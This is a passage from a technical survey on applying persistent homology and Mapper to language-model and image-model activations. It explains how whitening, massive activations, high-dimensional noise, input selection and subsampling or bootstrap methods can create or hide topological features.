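### Whitening

Whitening rescales a point cloud so that every direction has variance 1, which can help when a loop is long and narrow. For example, points along the sides of a 10 by 1 rectangle form a loop that dies at a scale of about 1, when the long sides connect. Whitening turns the rectangle into one of about 3.2 by 2.1, whose loop dies at a scale above 2.1.

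Whitening also enlarges directions that contain only noise. Suppose a ring of radius 1 has noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each of 50 further dimensions. The noise typically separates two points by about 0.1, which is small compared with the ring. After whitening, the noise separates them by about 10, while the ring is only 2.8 across.

Whitening can erase the data's shape when there are fewer points than dimensions. If an analyst whitens 1,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers within the 999 directions they span, every pair ends up the same distance apart, about 44.7, whatever the original arrangement, unless the vectors have exact linear dependencies. All edges then appear at once, and H1 is empty. Keeping only the leading principal components before whitening avoids this, but the analyst must then choose how many to keep.

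### A few very large coordinates

Large language models often produce activation vectors in which a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these massive activations are pervasive and traces their emergence to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also describes them in image-generating transformers.

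The effect of a large coordinate on a persistence diagram depends on whether that coordinate varies across vectors. If 1,023 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and one has standard deviation 100, that one accounts for 91% of the average squared Euclidean distance. The cloud is then close to a line, and a loop in the other coordinates is hard to detect. If the large coordinate equals 1,000 for every vector, it cancels out of every Euclidean distance.

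*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once a token develops a massive activation, its hidden state keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs and across later middle layers. Real clouds may mix such tokens with ordinary ones. The tokens with massive activations should then form a tight group far from the other points, which would produce a very long-lived component in H0 that reflects the type of token rather than its meaning.

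Switching to cosine distance does not solve the problem. If two vectors share a coordinate of 1,000 and their other 1,023 entries are random with standard deviation 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.999. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a case. Averaging hidden states over all tokens gave almost any two words, even randomly paired ones, a similarity of about 1.000, because one early token dominated the average. The experimenters had to exclude the first position.

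Centring removes a large value that all points share, but not one that varies between points. Before computing a diagram, an analyst can calculate each coordinate's share of the total variance, which equals its share of the average squared Euclidean distance between points. If a few coordinates account for most of the variance, the analyst should compute the diagram with and without them.

### Turning a diagram into numbers

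A persistence landscape represents each feature as a tent that runs from its birth to its death and has a height of half its lifetime. The first landscape is the highest tent at each scale, the second landscape is the second highest, and so on. Chazal and Michel state that no landscape value can change by more than the bottleneck distance, so the theorem's guarantee also applies to landscapes.

A persistence image places a small bump at each feature, usually weighted by lifetime, and adds the bumps on a grid. Its standard stability bound uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which sums the shifts in the best matching between two persistence diagrams instead of taking the largest. Many tiny shifts can add up to a large distance, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

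Counts of bars have no such bound. A Betti curve gives the number of features alive at each scale. On the clock, the loop is born at 0.518, so the count at scale 0.52 is 1. Enlarging the circle by 1% moves the birth to 0.523, and the count drops to 0. *Instability of the Betti Sequence for Persistent Homology* (2021) proves that the counts are unstable even under the 1-Wasserstein distance. *Persistence Curves* (2019) attributes this to the diagonal, because a feature counts as 1 however short its lifetime, but as 0 once its lifetime reaches zero. The area under the curve changes gradually because it equals the total lifetime of all features. *Euler and Betti curves are stable under Wasserstein deformations of distributions* (2022) calls a bound at each single scale "hopeless" and instead proves stability for the curve treated as a distribution.

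The H1 diagram of the square has one loop, with lifetime 0.414. Adding 50 loops of lifetime 0.01 changes the diagram by a bottleneck distance of only 0.005.

| Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Longest lifetime | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Peak of the first landscape | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| Total lifetime | 0.414 | 0.914 |
| Number of loops | 1 | 51 |
| Persistence entropy | 0 | 2.83 |

Keeping only the longest-lived features creates another instability. Bagchi, Majhi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings*, warn that the selection can change abruptly when lifetimes nearly tie. If one loop is born at 0.2 with a lifetime of 0.50, and another is born at 1.5 with a lifetime of 0.51, a tiny change in the data can move the birth of the most persistent loop from 1.5 to 0.2. They also point out that a stability bound does not ensure that different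 diagrams get different summaries. For example, a summary that equals 0 for every diagram is perfectly stable but cannot distinguish between any of them.

### Persistence entropy and sample size

Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total lifetime is spread over the bars. If p_i is the lifetime of bar i divided by the total lifetime, then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

*Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025) gives an example with five bars of lengths 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8, which have an entropy of 1.25. The maximum for five bars is ln 5 ≈ 1.61, reached when all have equal length. *Separating Topological Noise from Features using Persistent Entropy* (2016) gives the general range, from 0 to the logarithm of the number of bars.

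For H0, the number of bars follows directly from the number of points:

1. At scale 0, n distinct points form n components.
2. Each merger ends one component, and the last one never dies. H0 therefore has n − 1 finite bars, all with positive length.
3. The entropy is an average of ln(1/p_i) with weights p_i. An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, which here is ln(p₁/p₁ + p₂/p₂ + …) = ln(n − 1).
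4. The two are equal only when all the p_i are equal, that is, when all bars have the same length.

The maximum entropy in H0 is therefore ln(n − 1). If the software cuts off the infinite bar at some largest scale and includes it, there are n bars and the maximum is ln n. The twelve clock points reach ln 11 = 2.40 because their eleven finite bars all have length 0.518. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line also reach this maximum, as would twelve points that whitening has made equidistant. High entropy in H0 thus indicates even spacing rather than a complicated shape.

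Entropy also grows with the number of points sampled, even when the shape stays the same. For points placed at random on a line segment, it averages about 4.18 with 100 points and 6.48 with 1,000. Researchers have applied the measure to language models, where longer texts supply more tokens and would tend to have higher entropy for this reason alone. *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (2017) proposes dividing by the largest entropy possible for the same number of bars and the same longest and shortest bar. A simpler correction, dividing by ln(n − 1) for n points, reduces the dependence on sample size but does not remove it, since the two averages become 0.91 and 0.94. Comparing clouds with equal numbers of points is safer.

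*On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA* (2018) proves a bound on how much entropy can change when the data are perturbed, but the bound applies only if the perturbation is at most about an eighth of the mean bar length. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of bars. With 1,000 bars, a perturbation of 1% of the mean bar length can change the entropy by up to about 0.4. At the largest perturbation allowed, the bound is 3.8, more than half of the maximum entropy.

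### Long-lived loops that are not real

Analysts often treat a long lifetime as evidence that a loop is real, but a shape with no loop can also produce a long lifetime. For example, an arc that covers 330 degrees of the unit circle has no loop, and its ends are 0.518 apart. In a dense sample from this arc, the ends connect at that scale and form a loop that lasts until 1.73. The twelve clock points, which do come from a closed circle, produce a loop with the same birth and death.

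The H0 bars distinguish the two clouds. On the clock, the points first connect at 0.518, the same scale at which the loop is born. On the arc, the points connect at a very small scale, and the loop is born at a much larger one. A birth scale that is large relative to the spacing of the points suggests that the loop formed by bridging a gap in the shape.

Chen and Lin (2025), in *TUN*, trained a neural network to classify every loop as real or noise from the point cloud and each loop's birth and death. One of their examples is a closed surface that has no real loops but whose diagram contains a long-lived loop that is born late. They also show that two adjacent ellipses, which have two real loops, produce nearly the same diagram as a single closed curve, which has one.

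On 1,500 test shapes in four categories, splitting the loops into two groups by lifetime gave F1 scores between 0.45 and 0.65, where 1 means that a method finds every real loop and reports no false ones. A confidence band around the diagonal missed at least 85% of the real loops in every category. The network scored above 0.99 in all four categories. On computer-designed objects, a version of the network that used only the persistence diagram scored 0.96, so birth and death together carry much more information than lifetime alone.

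These scores probably overstate how well the network recognises real loops. Chen and Lin knew how many loops each shape has, but they had to decide which points of the diagram to label as real. They describe those points as typically early-born and long-lived, so the network may partly have learned this labelling rule. Chen and Lin tested it only on densely sampled two- and three-dimensional shapes, and it still missed some small loops that resembled noise. Nobody has comparable labels for activation clouds, so the network cannot simply be applied to them.

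Comparing births with H0 applies to activations, but the result can be ambiguous. A late-born loop may mean that the network arranges its inputs along an open curve, or that the dataset contains few inputs from one part of a closed ring. The analyst can try to distinguish these cases by collecting inputs that should fall in the gap. For example, if an apparent ring of clock times has no points between midnight and 4 a.m., prompts about those hours would show whether the ring closes.

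## How high dimension and sampling create or hide topological features

A persistence diagram can lack a clear loop even when the activations lie along a ring, because small variations in hundreds of coordinates add up. It can also show a loop when the activations don't form a ring, because of how the analyst chose the inputs or reduced the number of dimensions.

### How noise accumulates across coordinates

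Suppose two points lie a distance δ apart, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts each of them in each of d coordinates. Damrich and colleagues derive the effect on their distance:

1. In each coordinate, the difference between the two noise terms has mean 0 and variance 2σ².
2. The square of this difference therefore averages 2σ², and the squares add up to an average of 2σ²d over all coordinates.
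3. The noise is as likely to push the points apart as together along the line between them, so these shifts cancel on average. The new squared distance has mean δ² + 2σ²d.
4. Its variance is 8σ²(dσ² + δ²). When dσ² is much larger than δ², the standard deviation is about 2σ²√(2d).

The added amount grows in proportion to d, but its random variation grows only with √d. All distances therefore become nearly equal in high dimension, an effect called distance concentration.

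If a densely sampled circle of radius 1 has noise with σ = 0.1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, the noise adds about 20 to every squared distance between points, while the circle contributes at most 4, the square of its diameter. Without noise, the loop appears near scale 0 and dies at 1.73, where the squared distance is 3. With noise, it appears near √20 = 4.47 and dies near √23 = 4.80, so its death-to-birth ratio is only about 1.07.

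| Dimensions | Added to squared distances | Standard deviation | Death-to-birth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.28 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.8 | 1.007 |

These ratios come from average distances. If the noise added exactly 20 to every squared distance, the edges would still appear in the same order and the loop would survive with a shorter lifetime. Random variation in the added amount affects the loop more because it changes the order. In 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation of this variation is 2.8, almost as large as the difference of 3 between the squared distances at which the loop appears and disappears.

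This is consistent with the stability theorem, because noise of 0.1 per coordinate in 1,000 dimensions moves each point by about 3.2, more than three times the circle's radius. Under the theorem, births and deaths can then shift by more than 6, which is enough to remove the loop.

The same problem affects Mapper's clustering step, which is why the automatic procedure reduced a noisy ring to a single node. In the 1,000-dimensional example, single linkage with a threshold of 4 joins almost no points, and a threshold of 5 joins nearly all of them.

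"Noise" here means variation unrelated to the feature of interest, since a trained network usually gives the same activations for the same input. For a ring of weekdays, it would include the effect of everything else in the sentence. This variation may not be Gaussian, independent across coordinates, or equally large in each, so the calculation is only a guide to real activations.

### A noisy circle in 2, 20 and 50 dimensions

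Damrich and colleagues tested the effect with 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. They placed the circle at a random orientation in a space of up to 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.35 per coordinate.

In two dimensions, more noise left the loop's birth unchanged but made it die earlier. In 20 dimensions, noise delayed the birth. In 50 dimensions, it delayed both birth and death, and the true loop could no longer be distinguished from the spurious ones.

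They measured detection by dividing the gap between the longest and second-longest lifetimes by the longest. A score near 1 means one loop clearly stands out. They set the score to 0 if every loop had a death-to-birth ratio below 1.25, so the loop in the worked example, with a ratio of 1.07, would count as undetected.

With ordinary Euclidean distance and a noise level of 0.25, they found no persistent loop above about 30 dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the score reached 0 at a noise level of about 0.2. Average distances would still give a ratio of about 1.3 at both points, so random variation hides the loop at somewhat lower noise levels or in somewhat fewer dimensions than the averages imply.

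They then computed persistence diagrams with twelve other distances. For the circle in 50 dimensions, the main results were:

| Distance | Result as noise increased |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | score reached 0 at a noise level of about 0.2 |
| Distance-to-measure (DTM) | score reached 0 at about 0.15 |
| Fermat | no improvement over Euclidean |
| Shortest paths on a neighbour graph | modest improvement |
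| Distances in a two-dimensional UMAP or t-SNE map | very good |
| Effective resistance and diffusion distance | nearly perfect up to about 0.3 |

The DTM and Fermat distances preserved loops despite a few outliers in low-dimensional examples, but they do not help here because high-dimensional noise moves every point and leaves no reliable difference between crowded and sparse regions. UMAP and t-SNE, which draw high-dimensional data in a plane, did well on the circle, although t-SNE broke it in one run. Neither method can show an enclosed cavity in a flat map.

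### How spectral distances recover loops

Effective resistance and diffusion distance are spectral distances, which use the eigenvectors of a graph that joins each point to its k nearest neighbours. These neighbours can remain informative when distances are nearly equal, because points on the same side of a circle are still slightly closer on average than points on opposite sides.

Effective resistance depends on how many steps a random walker on this graph needs to get from one point to another and back. Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version because, in large graphs, the uncorrected version mostly reflects how many neighbours the two points have. Diffusion distance compares where two walkers, one starting at each point, are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

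Both distances take many routes into account, so one wrong edge has little effect on them. To demonstrate this, Damrich and colleagues added ten random edges to the neighbour graph of a noisy circle. The resulting shortcuts badly distorted shortest-path distances, but the effective resistances barely changed.

Spectral distances also did better than the alternatives on six datasets of gene activity in single cells, where biologists know how many cycles to expect. In malaria parasites, for example, both spectral methods found the two expected cycles, with scores above 0.9. Damrich and colleagues also traced the loops detected by the different methods through the data, and found that several of the most persistent ones were probably wrong.

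The advantage of spectral distances has limits. On a noisy torus with 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, although denser sampling helped. Spectral distances worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance, but they also failed when the dimension was high enough. Damrich and colleagues have no proof that these distances overcome high-dimensional noise. They suggest applying the distances to neural network activations but did not test this.

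They also chose the best settings for each distance using the known answer, which an analyst studying activations doesn't have. They tried two settings for effective resistance, four for diffusion distance and 24 for DTM, so this probably did not favour the spectral methods. An analyst should still report how the loop changes with k. The stability theorem does not remove the need for this check, because a small movement of the points can change which points are neighbours and so change the graph.

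### Few points in many dimensions

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved a result for a fixed number of points as the dimension grows without limit. They assume that the true point cloud occupies a fixed number of coordinates, smaller than the number of points, and that independent noise with the same variance σ² affects every coordinate.

In this limit, every distance is close to σ√(2d), so the points approach the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Exactly equidistant points have an empty H1 diagram, as in the whitening example. For the noisy cloud, Hiraoka and colleagues prove that:

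- births and deaths of loops grow like √d
- lifetimes of loops stay bounded, so their death-to-birth ratios approach 1
- the bottleneck distance between the true and noisy H1 diagrams stays bounded but does not shrink to 0 if the true diagram contains a loop.

The bottleneck distance can stay bounded here even when the loop is lost completely, because leaving a clean circle's loop unmatched requires a distance of only 0.87. Persistence entropy in H0 also approaches its maximum, as it does for any nearly equidistant points.

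In high dimensions, very small noise in each coordinate is enough to change the distances between points substantially. In a numerical example, Hiraoka and colleagues drew 500 points from a square with side 2 and used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003 per coordinate. In 10,000 dimensions, this noise adds 0.2 to every squared distance, so nearest neighbours that were typically 0.04 apart are then about 0.45 apart.

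Averaging can reduce the problem when the analyst knows which inputs share a value. If the unrelated variation is independent across prompts, the average over m prompts has noise variance σ²/m. For the circle in 1,000 dimensions, averaging 100 prompts per point would reduce the amount added to squared distances from 20 to 0.2 and raise the loop's ratio from 1.07 to 4. The seven weekday averages of Gupta and colleagues benefit from this. Without averaging, seven points in a large activation space would be close to the setting of the theorem.

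### Normalised principal components

Hiraoka and colleagues studied a remedy that keeps the first s principal components and rescales each to variance 1. Their theorem requires Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate and an s equal to the number of coordinates that the true cloud occupies.

Under these conditions, the points of the new diagram stay within a bounded distance of the true ones as the dimension grows. The theorem does not guarantee that the true loop reappears, and its proof shows that the leading components of the noisy cloud approach those of the noise alone. The remedy therefore corrects the scale of the diagram but does not recover the shape.

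Principal components can recover a circle much better when there are more points. A circle of radius 1 has variance 0.5 in each of its two directions. With 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions and σ = 0.1, noise produces a variance of at most about 0.04 in any direction of the sample. The first two components therefore lie close to the circle's plane, and keeping only these two reduces noise's contribution to squared distances from 20 to 0.04. With ten points in 100,000 dimensions and the same σ, noise alone produces a variance of about 110 in every direction of the sample, so the circle's 0.5 has almost no influence on which components come first.

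Damrich and colleagues compared ordinary and normalised principal components on a circle, two linked circles and a pinched circle shaped like a pair of eyeglasses. Normalising gave no consistent benefit. Keeping too many components retained noise, and keeping too few to represent the shape lost the loops. Effective resistance did about as well as principal components on the circle and better on the other two shapes, and it doesn't require the analyst to know the true dimension.

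### Why random clouds contain many short loops

Noise also creates loops. Four points form a loop in the Vietoris-Rips complex if the four sides of a quadrilateral appear before either diagonal, which happens when the two longest of the six distances have no point in common. If the distances came in random order, this would happen for a fifth of all sets of four points. The rate is somewhat lower for a Gaussian cloud, because a point far from the centre tends to be far from several other points. Other points usually help to fill such loops soon after they form, so a large cloud has many loops close to the diagonal of its persistence diagram.

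The Čech complex, another common construction, grows a ball around each point and fills a triangle only when its three balls share a point. Any three equidistant points form a loop, because the balls meet in pairs before all three meet. The loop's death-to-birth ratio is 2/√3, or about 1.15, regardless of the distance between the points.

The lifetime of a noise loop grows with the distances between points. According to Hiraoka and colleagues, the longest loop lifetime in a high-dimensional noisy cloud is about 0.109σ√d on the radius scale. With σ = 0.1, this is 0.11 in 100 dimensions and 1.09 in 10,000. A clean circle of radius 1 has a loop lifetime of only 1 on the same scale, so an analyst who ranks loops by raw lifetime would rank noise from the 10,000-dimensional cloud above a real circle.

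The same problem affects comparisons between layers. If the vectors in one layer are twice as long as those in another but have the same arrangement, all lifetimes double, but the death-to-birth ratios don't change.

Bobrowski and Škraba (2026), in *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles*, determined how large this ratio can become by chance among n random points in a fixed number of dimensions, as n grows. For loops, the largest ratio grows in proportion to log n / log log n. Increasing n from 1,000 to a million raises this expression by only about 50%.

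Large ratios are rare because they need many well-placed points. When r is large, a loop with ratio r needs at least about πr points spread evenly around an empty circle, so a ratio of 10 needs at least about 31. Across a broad class of distributions, the limit depends only on the dimension of the space and the type of hole, whereas raw lifetimes also depend on the density of the points.

This result supports judging loops by their ratios, but it doesn't provide a threshold for activations. Bobrowski and Škraba prove it for Čech complexes and only conjecture a similar result for Vietoris-Rips complexes. In hundreds of dimensions, reaching their limit would also take far more points than an activation study can collect. Even in three dimensions, the formula gives a value below 1 for a million points, although no ratio can be below 1. A ratio near 1 also doesn't prove that a loop is noise,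 since the true circle in 1,000 dimensions had a ratio of only 1.07.

### Does the number of neurons overstate the problem?

Activations may vary mainly along a few directions even if the layer has thousands of neurons. The calculation for noise can take this into account. If the noise has variance λ₁, λ₂, … along its principal directions, it adds 2(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) to the average squared distance. The relative variation of the noise part of the squared distance is √(2/D), where

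D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

D is often called the participation ratio. It equals d when all directions have the same variance and is smaller otherwise. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, with variance 1 along 20 directions and 0.01 along the other 980. Then D is about 44, and squared distances vary by about 21%, instead of the 4.5% expected if all 1,000 directions had equal variance. Basing a warning on the number of neurons alone would exaggerate how similar the distances are.

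An analyst can estimate D from the eigenvalues of the activation covariance. A second estimate is 2(m/s)², where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the squared pairwise distances. The two estimates agree for a Gaussian cloud, so a large difference suggests clusters, outliers or another departure from a single Gaussian.

A low D alone does not show that the diagram is reliable. If one coordinate has standard deviation 100 and 1,023 others have standard deviation 1, D is 1.2, but a loop of radius 1 in the smaller coordinates is still subject to noise from about a thousand of them. Variation along a few strong directions can also fill in a loop it crosses, as it does in two dimensions. The analyst should therefore calculate D with and without the dominant coordinates and compare the size of the expected loop with the total unrelated variance.

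A more direct check is to add a ring of known radius to activations without an apparent ring, assigning positions on it at random, and run the full analysis. Repeating this with different radii and directions shows how large a ring must be for the method to detect it. If the smallest detectable ring is larger than any plausible feature, failing to find a loop in the real data is weak evidence that none exists.

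### Reducing the dimension before the analysis

Keeping only the leading principal components can remove the feature of interest. If ten unrelated directions have variance 5 and a ring has variance 0.5 in each of its two directions, the first ten components omit the ring. Keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance would still omit it, because the ring accounts for only 2% of the total.

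Dimensionality reduction can also create a loop. If an open string passes over itself without touching, flattening it in the direction of the gap makes it meet itself and enclose a hole. Principal component analysis does this whenever the gap lies in a direction of small variance.

Ordered data provide a striking example. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied random walks, in which each point is the previous one plus an independent random step. With many more dimensions than steps, the position along the k-th principal component is proportional to

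cos(πkt/n),

where t is the step number and n is the length of the walk. The k-th component accounts for a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these curves.

A plot of the first two components is a smooth arc, which an analyst could mistake for a gradual change that the network has learned. The second and third components trace a curve that crosses itself, passing through the same point one sixth and five sixths of the way through the walk. An analyst who sets aside the first component as a trend and computes a persistence diagram from the next two will find a prominent loop.

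The projection creates this loop, which the original walk does not have. In the high-dimensional limit, the squared distance between two points of the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. Edges therefore appear in the same order as for evenly spaced points on a line, which never form a loop in the Vietoris-Rips complex.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied network parameters during training, not activations. Their result could also apply to activations of successive tokens in a text, or of one token in successive layers, if the steps between them are roughly independent. Plotting each principal component against the order of the data helps to detect the pattern. For a random walk, the first three components form half a wave, one wave, and one and a half waves. If the steps share a common direction, the first component follows that direction and the waves begin with the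 second.

### How the choice of inputs creates structure

#### Repeated and nearly identical inputs

Exact copies of a point don't change the loops in an ordinary Vietoris-Rips diagram, because they lie at distance 0 from the original. They do affect methods that count neighbours. On the twelve clock points, DBSCAN with a distance of 0.6 and a minimum of four points discarded every point. If the dataset contained each point twice, all of them would meet the minimum and Mapper would return the four-node ring, even though the copies add no information.

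Copies of an outlier can also stop the DTM from discounting it, because they count as its nearest neighbours. In a k-nearest-neighbour graph, if a point has more than k copies, the copies may connect only to one another and form a separate component.

Prompts made from templates are a milder case of repetition. If 20 templates each supply 500 prompts, the activations may split into 20 clusters that reflect template wording. Removing duplicates does not help, because all 10,000 texts differ. The analyst should report the number of templates, label the points by template, and check whether the feature also appears with new templates.

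#### Several tokens from one prompt

High dimension can make clusters caused by shared prompts look especially well separated. Suppose half of the total activation variance T comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between tokens within a prompt, with both halves spread over many directions. The squared distance between two tokens is then close to T if they come from the same prompt and close to 2T if they don't.

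With 100 prompts of 50 tokens each, the H0 diagram would then contain 99 bars that end near √(2T), while the bars for tokens merging within a prompt would end near √T. The ratio between these values is 1.41, compared with 1.07 for the noisy circle. An analyst could mistake the 100 prompt clusters for 100 well-separated concepts in the network.

A loop or branch made mostly of tokens from one or two prompts may not occur in other texts. Taking one token per prompt avoids this problem, as Rathore and colleagues did by taking one position per image. If the question requires several tokens per prompt, the analyst can remove whole prompts at a time and check whether the feature remains.

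#### Token position

Token position can be confused with meaning when one category of prompts is longer than another. If an analyst takes the last-token activations of short questions and long statements, the two groups differ in position as well as type, and either difference could cause a fork between them. A smooth path through the point cloud may likewise reflect changes in position instead of content.

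Comparing tokens at equal positions separates the two explanations. If this is impossible, the analyst can match the distribution of positions across categories, or vary the amount of neutral text before the token and check whether the branch moves. If the dataset includes the first token, which may have a massive activation, the analyst should repeat the analysis without it.

#### Unequal class sizes

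A class with few examples can appear to lack a loop that is visible in a larger class. For points placed randomly on a circle of radius 1, the loop forms only when the scale reaches the largest gap between neighboring points. That gap averages about 0.05 with 1,000 points and about 1.6 with ten, close to the scale of 1.73 at which the loop of a dense circle dies. Two classes of these sizes drawn from the same circle would therefore give very different diagrams.

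Larger classes also have more influence on the average activation and the principal components, so a lens based on the first component may mainly describe variation within the largest class. Drawing equal numbers of points from each class makes the diagrams easier to compare, but it changes the density of the combined cloud. A study of how often activations occur in natural text should keep the natural proportions and report the effect of balancing separately.

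#### Selecting activations with a large norm

Keeping only strongly activated vectors can create a hole in a point cloud that had none. If points follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1, about a third of them lie more than 1.5 from the centre. Keeping only these points leaves a ring around an empty disc of radius 1.5. The selection rule thus creates a loop that, in large enough samples, persists up to a scale of about 2.6 and reappears each time new points are drawn.

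The effect of removing low-norm points depends on dimension. In three dimensions, it leaves a hollow shell, which has an enclosed cavity but no lasting loop. In hundreds of equally important dimensions, nearly all points already have similar norms, so a moderate threshold removes few of them. Activations that vary along only two main directions are less exposed to high-dimensional noise but more exposed to false loops from a norm threshold. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds, including none, shows whether the hole grows with the threshold. If it does, the threshold is the more likely explanation for the loop.

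## Measuring sampling variation with subsamples and the bootstrap

Some features of a Mapper graph or persistence diagram depend on which images or texts the analyst collected, whereas a hole left by a norm threshold reappears in every new sample. To recognise the features that depend on the sample, the analyst needs to know how much the graph or diagram would change if it were recomputed with the same settings on another sample from the same source.

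The most direct way to measure sampling variation is to draw more samples. A researcher studying an image classifier can often run 20 fresh sets of images through it and compare the results. When suitable inputs are scarce, as with hand-annotated tweets, the researcher must estimate the variation from the one sample available. Subsampling draws smaller sets from that sample without replacement. The bootstrap draws sets of the original size with replacement, so some points appear several times and others not at all.

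### Subsampling confidence sets

Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2014), in *Confidence Sets for Persistence Diagrams*, used subsampling to decide which features of a diagram stand out from sampling noise. For a cloud of n points and a confidence level of 95%, the procedure is:

1. Choose a subsample size b. The theory requires b to grow with n, but more slowly than n/log n.
2. Draw many subsamples of b points and compute the Hausdorff distance between each one and the full cloud.
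3. Find q, the value that only 5% of these distances exceed, and set c = 2q.
4. Compute the diagram of the full cloud on the radius scale. Treat a feature as distinguishable from noise only if its lifetime exceeds 2c.

Step 4 is equivalent to drawing a band along the diagram's diagonal and ignoring every feature inside it. On the distance scale, all lifetimes double, so the threshold becomes 4c, or 8q.

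The method relies on the stability theorem, which bounds the bottleneck distance between the diagrams of the cloud and the underlying shape by the Hausdorff distance between the cloud and the shape. That Hausdorff distance is unknown, but the full cloud normally lies closer to the shape than a small subsample lies to the cloud. When it does, the subsample's distance from the shape is at most twice its distance from the cloud, which explains the factor of 2 in c. Fasy and colleagues prove that, for large n, the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams exceeds c with probability at most 5% plus an error term of order (b/n)^(1/4).

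The proof assumes independent points that lie exactly on a smooth closed shape with positive reach, and a density that varies smoothly and stays away from zero. The error term also shrinks slowly. It is an unknown constant times (b/n)^(1/4), which is 0.32 for n = 300,000 points and subsamples of b = 3,000. Reducing that factor to 0.05 would require subsamples of two points. The theorem therefore does not establish 95% coverage for a cloud of this size, although the method is usually conservative in practice.

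The result also depends on the subsample size b. For 10,000 random points on a circle of radius 1, subsamples of 500 points give a q of about 0.058, so a loop must last longer than 0.46 on the distance scale to pass. The circle's loop lasts about 1.7, so it passes. With subsamples of 100, q rises to about 0.24 and the threshold to 1.9, so the same loop fails. Both sizes are below n/log n, which is about 1,090 here. An analyst should choose b in advance or report the result for several values.

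Park, An and colleagues (2025) applied the method to time series in *Topological Periodicity Test (TopPT) via Confidence Bound of Time-Delay Embeddings*. They turned each series into a point cloud that forms a loop if the signal repeats, and accepted a loop only if its lifetime exceeded 2c and its birth was at most c. The birth condition helps exclude loops that form late, such as when the two ends of an open arc connect. In their synthetic tests, the method detected both periodic signals every time and never reported a loop for the four non-periodic ones. Widening the band to allow for measurement error reduced the detection rates to 70% and 46%.

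Park and colleagues also correct for trying several settings. An analyst who tries K settings chosen in advance runs each test at a level of 5%/K. For 20 settings, q becomes the value that only 0.25% of the Hausdorff distances exceed, which widens the band.

### When the band covers everything

One outlier can make the band too wide to be useful. If the outlier is 10 units from its nearest neighbor and each subsample contains less than 95% of the data, q is at least 10, and a loop would have to last longer than 80 on the distance scale to be significant. In experiments by Fasy and colleagues, adding a few outliers to a circle made its loop non-significant.

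High-dimensional noise has the same effect even without outliers, because it puts every point far from its neighbours. If the circle of radius 1 has noise of 0.1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, two points close together on the circle are typically 4.47 apart, and two on opposite sides are 4.90 apart. A point left out of a subsample is therefore more than 4 away from its nearest remaining neighbour, which puts q above 4 and the threshold above 32. The largest distance in the cloud is a little over 5, so no feature could pass.

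The method can work only if the largest distance between two points of the cloud is more than nine times the smallest, because otherwise no loop can exceed the threshold of 8q. This can be checked in advance, and many activation clouds will fail. Every subsample omits at least one point, so q is at least the smallest distance. No loop is born before the smallest distance or dies after the largest, so a loop's lifetime is at most the difference between them.

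Keeping only a few principal components can make the band narrow again. But the band then applies to the projected cloud, so it can't identify loops that the projection created.

### The bottleneck bootstrap

The subsampling band is wide partly because it bounds the movement of the points instead of measuring the change in the diagram. The bottleneck bootstrap measures the change directly:

1. Compute the persistence diagram of the n data points.
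2. Draw n points from them with replacement and compute a diagram in the same way.
3. Record the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and find η, the value that only 5% of the distances exceed. A feature counts as significant if its lifetime exceeds 2η.

Researchers have proved that this works for certain smoothed constructions. Chazal and Michel report a proof for diagrams built from a density estimate, which record the topology of the region where the estimated density exceeds a falling threshold. *Robust Topological Inference* (2014) proves it for the distance-to-measure (DTM) under additional assumptions, and gives similar results for the kernel distance, another smoothed distance to the data. In these constructions, the value at each location depends on many data points, so repeating or omitting one has little effect.

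No such guarantee covers the ordinary Vietoris-Rips diagram, which most activation studies would compute. Park and colleagues say they use subsampling for this reason. An analyst can still run the bottleneck bootstrap on a Vietoris-Rips diagram, but should describe the result as a heuristic.

Switching to a smoothed construction has costs of its own. Fasy and colleagues compared subsampling with an earlier bootstrap for density diagrams, which takes its band from the largest change in the estimated density:

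| Data | Subsampling | Density bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, 500 points | loop found | loop found |
| Circle with a sparse stretch, 1,000 points | loop found | loop missed |
| Two joined circles, 1,000 points | both loops found | one loop found |
| Circle or joined circles with a few outliers | loops missed | little affected by the outliers |

The density method handled outliers well but missed loops that subsampling found. All these shapes were in the plane, and density estimation becomes impractical in high dimension. The smoothing width was 0.3. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.3 fills about six millionths of a cube with sides of 1, so if 300,000 points were spread evenly through the larger cube, the smaller one would contain fewer than two. The DTM doesn't require a density estimate, but with it a noisy circle in 50 dimensions became undetectable even sooner than with Euclidean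 distance. The constructions for which the bootstrap is proven valid are thus poorly suited to raw activation vectors.

### Why a bootstrap sample is too sparse

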